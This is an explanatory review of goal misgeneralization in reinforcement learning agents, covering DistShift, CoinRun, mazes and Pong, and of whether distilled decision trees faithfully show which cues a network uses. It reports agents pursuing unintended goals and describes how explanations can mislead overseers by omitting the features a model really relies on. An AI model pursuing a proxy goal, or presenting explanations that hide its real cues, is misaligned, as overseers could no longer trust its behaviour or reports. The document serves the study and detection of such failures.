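The first failure could be a lack of skill, because the agent had never learned to get around lava that blocked its route. The second is better evidence of goal misgeneralization, because the agent could have finished by turning left and moving forward, and it made both moves in training. This meets Shah and colleagues' condition that the agent can still achieve the intended goal.

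It is less clear what goal the agent was pursuing instead. "Follow the wall" could describe a goal or just a shortcut, like "stay level with the opponent's paddle" in Pong. A cleaner test would move the goal but not the lava, so that the route along the wall stayed open. If the agent then walked past the goal to the empty top-right corner, it would clearly have kept its skill at getting around the room while disregarding the goal.

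The evidence from the randomized rooms consists of illustrations. The developers do not report how many layouts they tried or how often the agent failed, and Marton retells the case without adding measurements. All the numerical results for DistShift come from the original task.

The developers also state that uninterpretable policies showed the same behaviour, but they give no scores or paths for them. The neural networks scored higher than the trees in the original room, which means they usually took a shorter route. The networks may well have failed when the goal and lava moved, but probably not because they had learned to follow the wall all the way around.

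### A fault the readers expected

DistShift is a favourable case for reading a policy. The Farama Foundation says the game is meant to test whether an agent can generalize, and it has two slightly different variants so that researchers can train on one and test on the other. The SYMPOL developers chose it to show how to detect goal misgeneralization. They knew that the goal and the lava had never moved during training, so they had good reason to expect a memorized route before they saw the tree.

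Reading the tree revealed which route the agent had learned and which cue it followed, but it was not the only practical way to find the fault. The developers argue that a tester without a readable policy would need other tools or complex test cases. In DistShift, however, the obvious test is to move the goal, which they did to confirm their reading. The Pong finding was more surprising because the researchers had no particular reason to suspect the opponent's paddle.

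The tree was also small enough to read at a glance, and it used features that are easy to understand, such as whether the cell ahead contains lava. SYMPOL's trees for five control tasks, including CartPole, averaged about 50 tests and leaves after pruning. This count excludes MiniGrid because pruning its trees requires extra rules, such as that a cell containing a wall cannot also contain lava.

A distilled tree might have worked as well here. The SYMPOL paper warns that distillation often loses information, but on DistShift the distilled trees scored at least as well as the networks they imitated.

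### Reading the repaired tree

The developers then retrained the agent with domain randomization, in this case by varying the positions of the goal and the lava during training. Following the wall no longer led reliably to the goal, so recognising the goal now affected the reward. They show two randomized rooms in which the new agent avoids the lava and reaches the goal, but again give no success rate.

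They also publish the new tree as code, which they do not do for the original one. In condensed form, it is:

```
if goal on left:                 turn left
elif goal on right:              turn right
elif wall two cells ahead:
    if goal diagonally ahead on right:
        if lava on right:        turn left
        else:                    move forward
    elif goal directly ahead:    move forward
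    else:                        turn left
elif lava directly ahead:        turn right
else:                            move forward
```

Four of the tree's seven tests check for the goal, two for lava and one for a wall. The tree now detects the goal, but only within one cell of the agent. When neither the goal nor lava is nearby, the agent walks until there is a single free cell between it and the wall, then turns left. In an empty room, this soon leads it around a circuit one cell in from the walls. The new agent still circles the room much as the old one did, but it turns towards the goal when it comes close enough.

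In MiniGrid's default room, which is only five free cells high, this circuit passes within one cell of all the other cells. In a much larger empty room with the goal in the middle, the agent could circle until time ran out. The retrained policy appears to depend on the size of the room, another feature that may have stayed constant in training. The limitation comes partly from the agent's small view and lack of memory, which would make it hard for any such tree to search a large room.

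The code also contains a more dangerous fault. Suppose the agent faces a wall two cells away, with lava in the cell between them, the goal diagonally ahead on the right, and a free cell directly to the right. The third test succeeds because of the wall, and the next one because of the goal. The tree then checks for lava on the right, finds none, and moves the agent forward into the lava. The tree tests for lava directly ahead only when there is no wall two cells ahead.

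These two failures are predictions from the code, not test results. The lava failure may be rare, since it requires a particular arrangement of four cells. Training may have included few or no examples of that arrangement. Both illustrated runs ended at the goal, so neither could have revealed the lava failure. A tester could check for it by building the arrangement.

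## CoinRun: a known wrong goal in agents without a readable policy

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, where the agents were neural networks that played from pixels. Researchers found it by guessing from the game's design what might go wrong, moving the coin, and watching what the agent did, rather than by reading a policy. In DistShift, by contrast, the developers had a tree that pointed to the fault before they moved anything.

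### Moving the coin

A program generates a new layout for each CoinRun level. The agent starts at the left and must get past lava, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin gives the only reward and ends the level. The screen shows only the agent's surroundings, so the coin is out of sight for most of the level.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent's network received one frame at a time and had no memory. They then tested the agent on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. It still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the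 end of the level.

The agent sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a raw count of coins can misleadingly suggest that it was trying to get the coin and often failing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%.

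With 50,000 levels, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, so luck does not explain the gap of 3.63 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also show a level in which the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with another training algorithm, V-MPO, and 10 random seeds, and made the coin invisible as a control. The average reward over 1,000 episodes hardly changed, so the agent had probably collected coins only by chance. In Pong, the unfamiliar picture could have caused the drop in score when the opponent disappeared. Confusion is unlikely to explain the CoinRun result, because it would have lowered the reward.

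### Running right or reaching the wall

"Get to the end of the level" could mean reaching the last wall or moving right. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues separated the two meanings. PPO's policy is the actor, and the value function that helps train it is the critic.

To test the critic, they compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference.

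A test of the actor let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, even though the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

"Move right" describes an action more than an outcome, so it is debatable whether it counts as a goal. Koch and colleagues tried their formal test, which compares explanations of a path with and without a goal, on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 gridworld. For a path to the place where the goal used to be, the explanation with a goal was about eight million times as probable. For a path that was random until it met a memorized route, the explanation without a goal was about 14 times as probable.

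They did not apply this test to CoinRun. The test requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in a large environment. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a wrong goal therefore rests on an informal judgement about its behaviour, though the moved coins, the invisible coin and the permeable wall all support that judgement.

### Attribution maps of the network

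Koch and colleagues also made attribution maps by measuring how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes highlighted enemies and saws too. The signs of these effects were hard to interpret, since a saw could appear to raise the estimate. They concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

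*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the project by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021), describes an earlier, more reassuring analysis of another CoinRun network. That analysis credited the coin with raising the critic's estimate and found an internal feature that clearly seemed to detect coins. But when Koch and Langosco ran the same published network on levels with moved coins, it ignored the coin just as their own agent did.

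Both findings can be true, because the coin and the end wall appear together in every ordinary level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 0.2 when the end comes into view. A network could add 0.2 for the wall and nothing for the coin, 0.1 for each, or 0.2 for the coin alone. All three would make the same estimates in training, but maps of two would highlight the coin. Even a perfect map of the critic would not show what the actor does, as the permeable wall demonstrated.

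When jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive credit. Several features now responded to coins, but in combination with saws or coloured ground, and the researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They got clearer results when they followed the critic's estimate through a whole episode. The estimate rose far more as the agent approached the wall than it did near the coin.

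Jacob Hilton, who had helped the researchers with the tools, raised two problems in a comment. The network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different version of the game. The researchers also used these levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect, so they could have left out a coin feature whose effect had become weak.

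*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses maps, comparing five CoinRun agents with two attribution methods, but the agents trained on only 10 levels for a million steps each. Agents can memorize that few levels. If they did, a map may reveal more about the memorized route than about a goal that would carry over to new levels.

### Mazes, keys and chests

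Koch and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later found a more mixed pattern in a maze network from the same project, trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The network apparently had two goals, and the maze's layout influenced which one it pursued.

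Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Replacing these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most probable move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to the corresponding spot in the maze.

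These edits are much stronger evidence than an importance map because they show that the channels influence the mouse's moves. But the mouse often walked past the cheese. So finding a coin detector in a CoinRun network would not show that the agent pursues coins, even if the detector had some influence on its play.

In the second maze task, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently chose the star, following colour over shape. In a much larger experiment, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found instead that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. The experiment trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some with one goal and others with two in succession, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects.

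The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

*P*(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that SYMPOL uses. A difference of 1 means that the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. A goal from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, so watching an agent pursue its latest goal would not reveal everything it had learned to seek. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without examining the network.

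In the last task of Koch and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its keys shown in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because the agent encountered keys more often than rewards.

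### Training the wrong goal away

The oldest remedy is to move the coin during training. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. As this share rose, agents missed the coin less often on their way to the end, but adamShimi, commenting on the jbkjr and Langosco post, noted that they also died or got stuck more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent the failure, while adamShimi read the original chart as showing that 2% only cut the failures to a third.

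Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin's positions were spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents learned to collect coins anywhere. Even these small shifts would sometimes make an agent that just ran right miss its reward.

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the goal without giving the agent any rewards from levels with moved coins. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, recorded images from the first 50 steps of play in 50 such levels and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the one for the coin.

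After 100,000 more steps of training with the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. Another version, trained without information about which candidate was correct, pursued both and reached 65.42%. Both clearly improved on the baseline's 55.50%, but ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins. It also needed levels with moved coins, so someone had to have collected cases in which the two goals diverged. The human's role resembles reading a policy, except that the person inspects possible goals instead of the rule that chooses moves.

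*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help when a measure of its uncertainty was high. But an agent that has learned to run right may be quite certain of its next move as it passes the coin, and so may not ask for help.

The 2025 work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is more general, because the designer does not need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn. Standard training maximizes the average return over levels. They propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead:

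choose *π* to minimize the maximum over levels *θ* of [*V*\*(*θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*)]

Here *V*\*(*θ*) is the best possible expected return in level *θ*, and *V*(*π*, *θ*) is the expected return of policy *π* there. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one level in 100 has the coin behind the agent. A policy that always runs right loses at most 0.01 on average, so standard training may converge on it. But its regret in that one level can be as high as 1, and an adversary that picks the level with the most regret would always choose that level.

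They prove that a policy within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best return after deployment. The proof is short if the policy can observe the whole level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that has regret of at most *ε* in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, so it doesn't cover levels with a moved coin if the level generator can't produce them.

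Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on two cheese mazes and a game with keys and chests, not on CoinRun. One of their methods, PLR⊥, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. When the program calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when the goals diverged in only one of every 100,000 levels.

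Regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside such small games. The practical alternative is to estimate it from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. An agent rarely achieves a high return when chests are scarce, so the estimated regret was too low in the levels that mattered most. The approach also needs a correct reward in those rare levels.

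### What a readable policy would have to contain

Nobody appears to have published a readable policy for CoinRun and used it to look for the wrong goal, even in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is still the DistShift tree, which Marton presents again in a 2026 thesis. A CoinRun version would need a list of the objects in the game. Kohler and colleagues got their Atari lists from OCAtari, which does not cover CoinRun, but the program that generates CoinRun's levels could supply one. The list would have to include the coin, because otherwise the coin's absence from the policy's rules would not show that the agent ignores it. An object list would not prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal, since agents given such lists still relied on shortcuts in the simplified Atari games of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

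A stripped-down policy that pursues the coin might look like this:

```
if hazard_ahead:
    action = JUMP_RIGHT
elif coin.visible and coin.x < player.x:
    action = LEFT
else:
    action = RIGHT
```

Without the two middle lines, the policy just runs right. The important test is whether the coin is behind the agent, because going right is sensible under either goal when the coin is ahead or not visible.

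But in ordinary levels the coin is almost never behind the agent, so this test would almost never succeed and including it would not help in training. A tree trained directly on those levels would probably lack the test, and a reader could correctly predict that the tree would run past a moved coin. If the tree were distilled from a network, the missing test would be much weaker evidence about the network, because the games used for distillation would contain no examples of turning back for a coin even if the network would do so. Adding levels with moved coins would supply examples, but the network's behavior could then be observed directly, without the tree.

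A test for the coin could also mislead a reader. A policy might check whether the coin is visible because it marks the end of the level, where there are no more enemies to jump over. The reader would have to follow the branch to its action and ask what happens when the coin is elsewhere.

The game with keys and chests needs a less obvious test, comparing the number of keys held with the number of chests left. Suppose a training maze has *k* keys and 2*k* chests. After opening *n* chests, the agent holds at most *k* − *n* keys, while 2*k* − *n* chests remain. It can therefore use every key it collects, so the rule "collect any key you can reach" never wastes effort. In mazes where keys outnumber chests, a sensible agent stops collecting when it has enough keys for the remaining chests. To find the fault in a readable policy, a reader would have to notice that this comparison was missing, even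 though no training maze required it.

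## Whether a distilled tree shows which cue the network uses

A tree distilled from a network that plays Pong may contain a test on the opponent's paddle even if the network doesn't depend on that paddle. The tree is a second policy fitted to the network's actions, and two policies can choose the same action based on different cues. Reading the tree is enough if the tree itself will play, but not if the network will play and the tree only serves to explain it.

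### How INTERPRETER copies a network

INTERPRETER, the distillation method of Kohler and colleagues, extracts a short program from a trained network in a few minutes. It first drops features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. It then repeats a loop much like VIPER's, ten times in all:

1. The current tree plays 10,000 steps of the game, and INTERPRETER records the states. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
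2. The network chooses an action for every recorded state.
3. INTERPRETER adds the difference between each pair of features, such as the player's height minus the ball's, to the description of each state.
4. It pools the new states with those from earlier rounds and fits a new tree with a limited number of leaves.

Finally, the ten trees play the game, and INTERPRETER keeps the one with the highest score and turns it into Python code.

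The number of pairwise differences grows quickly with the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features, and even the 54 that ever change form 1,431 pairs. CART, a standard algorithm, fits the trees. At each node, it tries every feature and threshold, chooses the split that best separates the network's actions, and does not revise it later.

The final selection favours trees that play well, whether or not they resemble the network. In Pong, trees with 16 nodes outscored the network they were trained to imitate, so they cannot have been exact copies of it.

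Kohler and colleagues publish a Pong program that scores 15.5. With the moves renamed, it is equivalent to this:

```
if player.y - ball.y <= -0.59:
    if ball.x <= -0.61:                 UP
    elif player.y - ball.y <= -0.81:    DOWN
    else:                               STAY
elif ball.x <= 0.05:
    if opponent.y <= 0.25:              DOWN
    else:                               UP
elif ball.x - ball.y > -0.20 and player.y - ball.y > -0.43:

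UP
else:                                   STAY
```

The positions are on a rescaled axis, with *y* still increasing downwards. One of the six conditions uses the opponent's height, and that condition matters only while the ball is roughly in the opponent's half. It moves the paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low, which is the opposite of staying level with the opponent. The program therefore uses the opponent's paddle, but not through the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues described.

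Kohler and colleagues could replace the opponent's height with the ball's in this condition without changing the score in normal Pong. If the two versions play equally well, the network's actions in that game may do little to determine which one CART selects.

### A split that could go either way

CART can choose the wrong cue. Suppose, for example, that one node has to separate 10,000 states by the network's move, which is up in half of them and down in the other half. The node can use one of two tests, "the ball is above the player" or "the opponent is above the player", which give the same answer in 9,900 states and different answers in 100.

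If the network followed the ball test exactly, CART would find a perfect split on the ball and choose it. But a network's rule is rarely that simple. Say the ball test predicts the network's move in 9,600 states, and let *x* be the number of conflicting states in which it does so. The opponent test is then right in the other 100 − *x* conflicting states, so in total it predicts the move in

9,600 − *x* + (100 − *x*) = 9,700 − 2*x* states.

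If each test's errors are spread evenly between up and down, CART splits on the opponent whenever *x* is below 50. The two tests differ by at most one percentage point, and the choice between them depends entirely on 1% of the data.

The first of two hypothetical networks reacts to where the ball was a few frames ago and ignores the opponent. Since the opponent's paddle also trails the ball, the paddle's height may predict this network's moves better than the ball's current height does. With *x* = 20, the opponent test correctly predicts 9,660 moves and the ball test 9,600. CART therefore splits on the opponent, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network uses the opponent as a shortcut.

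The second network follows the opponent's paddle but uses the paddle's direction of motion to correct for the delay, so its moves fit the ball's current height. With *x* = 80, the opponent test predicts only 9,540 moves, so CART splits on the ball and the reader misses a real shortcut.

A larger tree that also had the earlier positions might recover both rules, but a readable tree has to stay small. Letting the tree play in step 1 does not help much in Pong either, because the opponent follows the ball however the tree plays, so their positions stay correlated. It can break correlations that the network's own behaviour created, since a tree that plays badly can leave the network's usual route.

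*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ambiguity with COMET, which models the game instead of an agent. COMET recorded the emulator's memory while a person played one game of Pong, about 8,000 steps. It then used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to model how each object moves.

COMET correctly identified byte 56 as the ball's vertical speed, but also misidentified it as the opponent's speed. The regression produced the rule "the opponent moves at the ball's speed" because it is simpler than the opponent's real script and holds in the vast majority of steps.

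Dillies and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to change the ball's speed in memory and check whether that directly affects how the opponent's position updates. The other is to have a language model pick the most sensible rule. That could work for a game, whose rules usually make sense, but it would be a poor way to explain an agent. A language model asked for the most sensible account of a Pong policy would probably say that the agent watches the ball, whether or not it does.

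In Freeway, a simple intervention revealed a mistake in COMET's rule for moving the cars. The rule included a byte that stays at −1 until the game is over. Changing it had no effect on the cars' speed, so the byte was not controlling them.

### Perfect agreement with the wrong features

A tree can match the original policy in every state without having found the right features, as one of INTERPRETER's own results shows. Kohler and colleagues distilled a rule that a human expert had written for fertilizing maize in a simulator. They describe the rule as applying 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The distilled program matched the rule's actions with 100% accuracy.

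However, the program's five tests compare nitrogen with days since planting (twice), grain weight, growth stage and biomass. Because the crop's growth follows the calendar, these quantities can stand in for the date. Kohler and colleagues report that an agronomist found the program's important features sensible, and they may well be. But a reader of the program would conclude that the expert's rule checks biomass, when the rule apparently only counts days.

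The first theorem in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still leave out the features that make a model untrustworthy, if other features contain the same information. Fidelity here is 1 − *L*, where *L* is the explanation's average disagreement with the model on the data.

A second theorem covers imperfect copies. A misleading explanation exists if

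*L* + 2*ε*ᴿ + *ε*ᴬ ≤ *ε*₊.

Here *L* is the error of the best unrestricted explanation, and *ε*ᴿ is the disagreement between the model and its best substitute that doesn't use the objectionable features. *ε*ᴬ is the error added by also leaving those features out of the explanation, and *ε*₊ is the error that the reader will tolerate.

Suppose a Pong network follows the opponent, the best tree disagrees with it in 3% of states, a network that follows the ball disagrees with it in 1%, and *ε*ᴬ is negligible. The left side is then 5%, so a reader who accepts 95% agreement could accept a tree that never uses the opponent as a cue. The theorem guarantees that such a tree exists, but not that CART will find it.

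Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built misleading explanations for a bail classifier that used race and gender. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw an explanation that left out those features.

Policies that agree perfectly in one setting can also differ in another. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, 82 of 100 networks behaved identically, perfectly copying an expert taxi driver that had to complete five jobs. When the researchers tested five of these networks with seven jobs, two always failed, one always succeeded, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.94.

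### What fidelity and reward measure

Recent papers still measure a distilled tree mainly by how often it chooses the same action as the network. *ReShap* (2026) reports this rate for three kinds of readable model. In Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, one of its training algorithms produced agents that each repeated a single action throughout the recorded games. A model that always outputs that action would match such an agent perfectly in those games, whatever cues the agent uses.

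*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) also measures fidelity by agreement on 20,000 held-out examples. It counts which features the trees test most often and presents these counts as an audit trail for the controller. The distance to the nearest target ranks first, with 18% of splits. The counts describe the trees accurately, but as evidence about the networks they have the same weakness as a single split, because a feature's count can include splits that would have worked almost as well on a correlated feature.

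The tree and the network often disagree in far more than 1% of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network into a tree with 100 leaves that chose the same action in 78.3% of test states. In the other 21.7%, the network could be following a cue that is missing from the tree.

Even high agreement on fresh examples can be misleading. Distillation is a form of imitation, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that an imitator can mistake a correlate of the expert's actions for their cause. In the paper's example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and a network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on.

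They recreated this in Pong by printing the previous action on the screen as a number. Networks given the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out examples better than networks without it, but scored worse when they played. INTERPRETER is less exposed to this problem because it collects new states with its own trees, but those states still come from the normal game.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* compares rewards instead of actions. For each method, it compares the reward of the trained policy with the reward of the tree that people would read, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. Averaged over five control tasks, *d* was 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for distilled trees of depth 8, and −0.02 for trees trained directly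 with SYMPOL, the paper's own method.

The averages conceal a great deal of variation:

| Task | Network's reward | Distilled tree's reward (depth 8) | *d* for distilled tree | *d* for SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Acrobot | −71 | −75 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| LunarLander | 256 | −150 | 8.16 | 0.37 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 96 | −1.17 | −1.04 |
| Pendulum | −169 | −854 | 4.10 | 0.47 |

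In LunarLander, distillation lowers the score from 256 to −150, so the tree is clearly a different policy from the network and a poor guide to it. In MountainCar, a gain of one point gives a *d* of −1.17 because the scores hardly vary between runs. SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because its negative value in MountainCar offsets the positive ones.

A large *d* is a good reason to distrust a distilled tree, but a small *d* does not show that the tree uses the same cues as the network. In Acrobot, the tree and the network earn nearly the same reward but might still rely on different features. For SYMPOL, both rewards come from the same tree, so *d* measures only the difference between validation and test runs.

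*The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a 2019 guide to data analysis, points out that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. When a distilled tree plays as well as the network, as in Pong, a developer could deploy the tree instead.

### Setting the cues in conflict

When the network has to stay, the most direct way to find out which cue it follows is to make the cues disagree and see what it does. For Pong, the test could work like this:

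1. Take 1,000 ordinary states in which the ball is approaching the agent.
2. Move the opponent's paddle so that the ball is above the agent's paddle and the opponent is below it, or the reverse.
3. Give each edited state to the original network and record its move.
4. Count the moves towards the ball and the moves towards the opponent.

If the network moves towards the ball 850 times, towards the opponent 50 times and not at all 100 times, the opponent determines about 6% of its 900 moves. A tree with a test on the opponent would then exaggerate the shortcut, at least for these states. The count should also be broken down by the ball's position, since a network could use different cues at different distances. In the Pong program above, for example, the test on the opponent applies only when the ball is far from the agent.

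A network that takes pixels needs four consistent frames, so the tester should write the opponent's new height into the emulator's memory for several steps instead of pasting a paddle into one image. The edited states may still differ from those in the network's training data. As a control, the tester can move the opponent by similar amounts while keeping it on the same side of the agent, above or below, as the ball. If the network also makes mistakes in this control, the edit itself is causing errors. The tester can also use the rare moments in normal play when the ball and opponent are on opposite sides of the agent, which need no editing.

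De Haan and colleagues offer a systematic way to find informative states. They train one network that can imitate the expert from any subset of the variables, find the states where its predictions from different subsets differ most, and query the expert only in those states. Each query to a human expert takes time, but a trained network used as the expert can label thousands of states in seconds. For a Pong network, one could fit one tree without the ball's height and another without the opponent's, then query the network wherever the two trees choose different actions.

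The closest published example with original networks is the maze experiment by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who gave agents trained to reach a yellow line a choice between an object with its colour and an object with its shape. They tested each agent in 1,000 mazes and counted which object it reached first. Agents heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible object by accident in about 20% of mazes, so reaching one object first 80% of the time counted as a full preference. They used episode length to check whether an agent was still competent, since trained agents took about 4 steps and random ones 96.

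Suau and colleagues came closest to querying single states when they switched the colour of the signal in the agent's record and measured how the agent's action probabilities changed. Moving the coin in CoinRun and the cheese in the mazes also put two cues in conflict, but in those experiments the researchers watched whole episodes.

The evidence in Pong is less direct. Freezing the opponent makes the cues conflict, but the published results include only final scores. Hiding the opponent removes one cue without creating a conflict. Dillies and colleagues show one frame in which a PPO network chose the correct move when the opponent was visible, but moved down and missed the ball when the opponent was hidden. This shows that the network's move depended on the opponent in that frame, but not that the network was using the opponent to locate the ball. Nobody appears to have distilled a tree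 from a Pong network and then counted how often that network follows each cue when the cues conflict.

Such a count applies only to the network that produced it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and offered them pairs of other objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who retrains a network therefore has to repeat the test, even if the new tree looks the same as the old one.

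## Removing a shortcut by pruning concepts or editing the program

Researchers have stopped Pong policies from using the opponent's height as a shortcut in two ways. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the concept vocabulary and trained a new SCoBot. Kohler and colleagues kept the program that INTERPRETER had produced and changed one variable name, so that a test checked the ball's height instead of the opponent's.

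| | Removing the opponent | Editing the program |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20 million frames | none |
| Normal Pong, before | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| Normal Pong, after | 17.5 | about the same |
| Modified game | invisible opponent | frozen opponent |
| Modified game, before | level of random play | score dropped |
| Modified game, after | played well | no drop |

The scores of 17.2 and 17.5 have standard deviations of nearly 2 points, so they are effectively equal. The original agent had learned a shortcut that it did not need for a high score.

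### Four ways to prune a SCoBot

A person can prune a SCoBot at four points between the screen and the joystick:

- **Objects and their properties.** In Pong, the person could drop the scores or the colours of the objects.
- **Relational functions.** The function that names an object's colour is useless in Pong.
- **The objects a function applies to.** The agent could still receive the vertical distance from its paddle to the ball, but not to the opponent.
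- **Actions.** The person can remove joystick moves that do nothing or duplicate others.

Pruning actions requires some knowledge of the game. Delfosse and colleagues suggest keeping only "up" and "down" in Pong, but in the Atari version "right" moves the paddle up and "left" moves it down, so an agent limited to "up" and "down" could not move its paddle. In their experiments, they kept "left" and "right".

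To stop the agent from using the shortcut, they removed the opponent as an object, along with every relation calculated from it. They pruned several other things at the same time, including colours, orientation and two moves that also press the fire button, so the comparison with the original agent does not isolate the effect of removing the opponent. Training on the smaller vocabulary took 5 hours 42 minutes, compared with 7 hours 41 minutes before.

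The new agent was bound to score as well against an invisible opponent as against a visible one, apart from chance, because its input leaves out the opponent in both versions of the game and the opponent plays as usual. Its score of 17.5 in normal Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is.

Pruning may have lowered the score in Boxing, where the guided SCoBots scored 69 and the unguided ones 97. Delfosse and colleagues had removed the boxers' previous positions and the functions for speed and velocity, so the agent could not tell how either boxer was moving. They did not test whether this caused the lower score.

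### Changing one variable

The edited part of the Pong program looks like this, with the rest unchanged:

```
elif ball.x <= 0.05:
    if ball.y <= 0.25:      DOWN    # was opponent.y
    else:                   UP
```

In normal Pong, this edit changes few decisions. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle typically differ by about 4 pixels (3 on average), over a range of 156. The original and edited programs choose different moves only when the threshold lies between those heights, which should happen in about 3/156, or 2%, of the frames that reach this test. When the opponent freezes, the heights can differ much more, and only the edited program still responds to the ball.

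The substitution also depends on the threshold of 0.25, which INTERPRETER fitted to the opponent's height. This threshold works for the ball only if 0.25 marks roughly the same place on the screen for both objects. A high correlation does not guarantee this, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Suppose a goalkeeper in another game always moves a quarter as far from the centre line as the ball does, so their heights are perfectly correlated. If heights are measured in pixels from the top of the screen and the centre is at 110, a test for whether the goalkeeper is lower than 120 succeeds when the ball is lower than 150. Replacing the goalkeeper with the ball in this test but leaving the threshold at 120 would make it succeed far too often. In Pong, the opponent tries to stay level with the ball, so the two heights are nearly equal as well as correlated.

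The edit replaces the opponent's position with the ball's height but keeps the learned reaction. While the ball is roughly in the opponent's half, the program still moves its paddle down when the ball is high and up when it is low. This evidently works in Pong, though it differs from the simple rule "move level with the ball". The same substitution would make no sense in a condition that used the opponent's position to decide where to aim, because the ball's height does not show which part of the court the opponent has left open.

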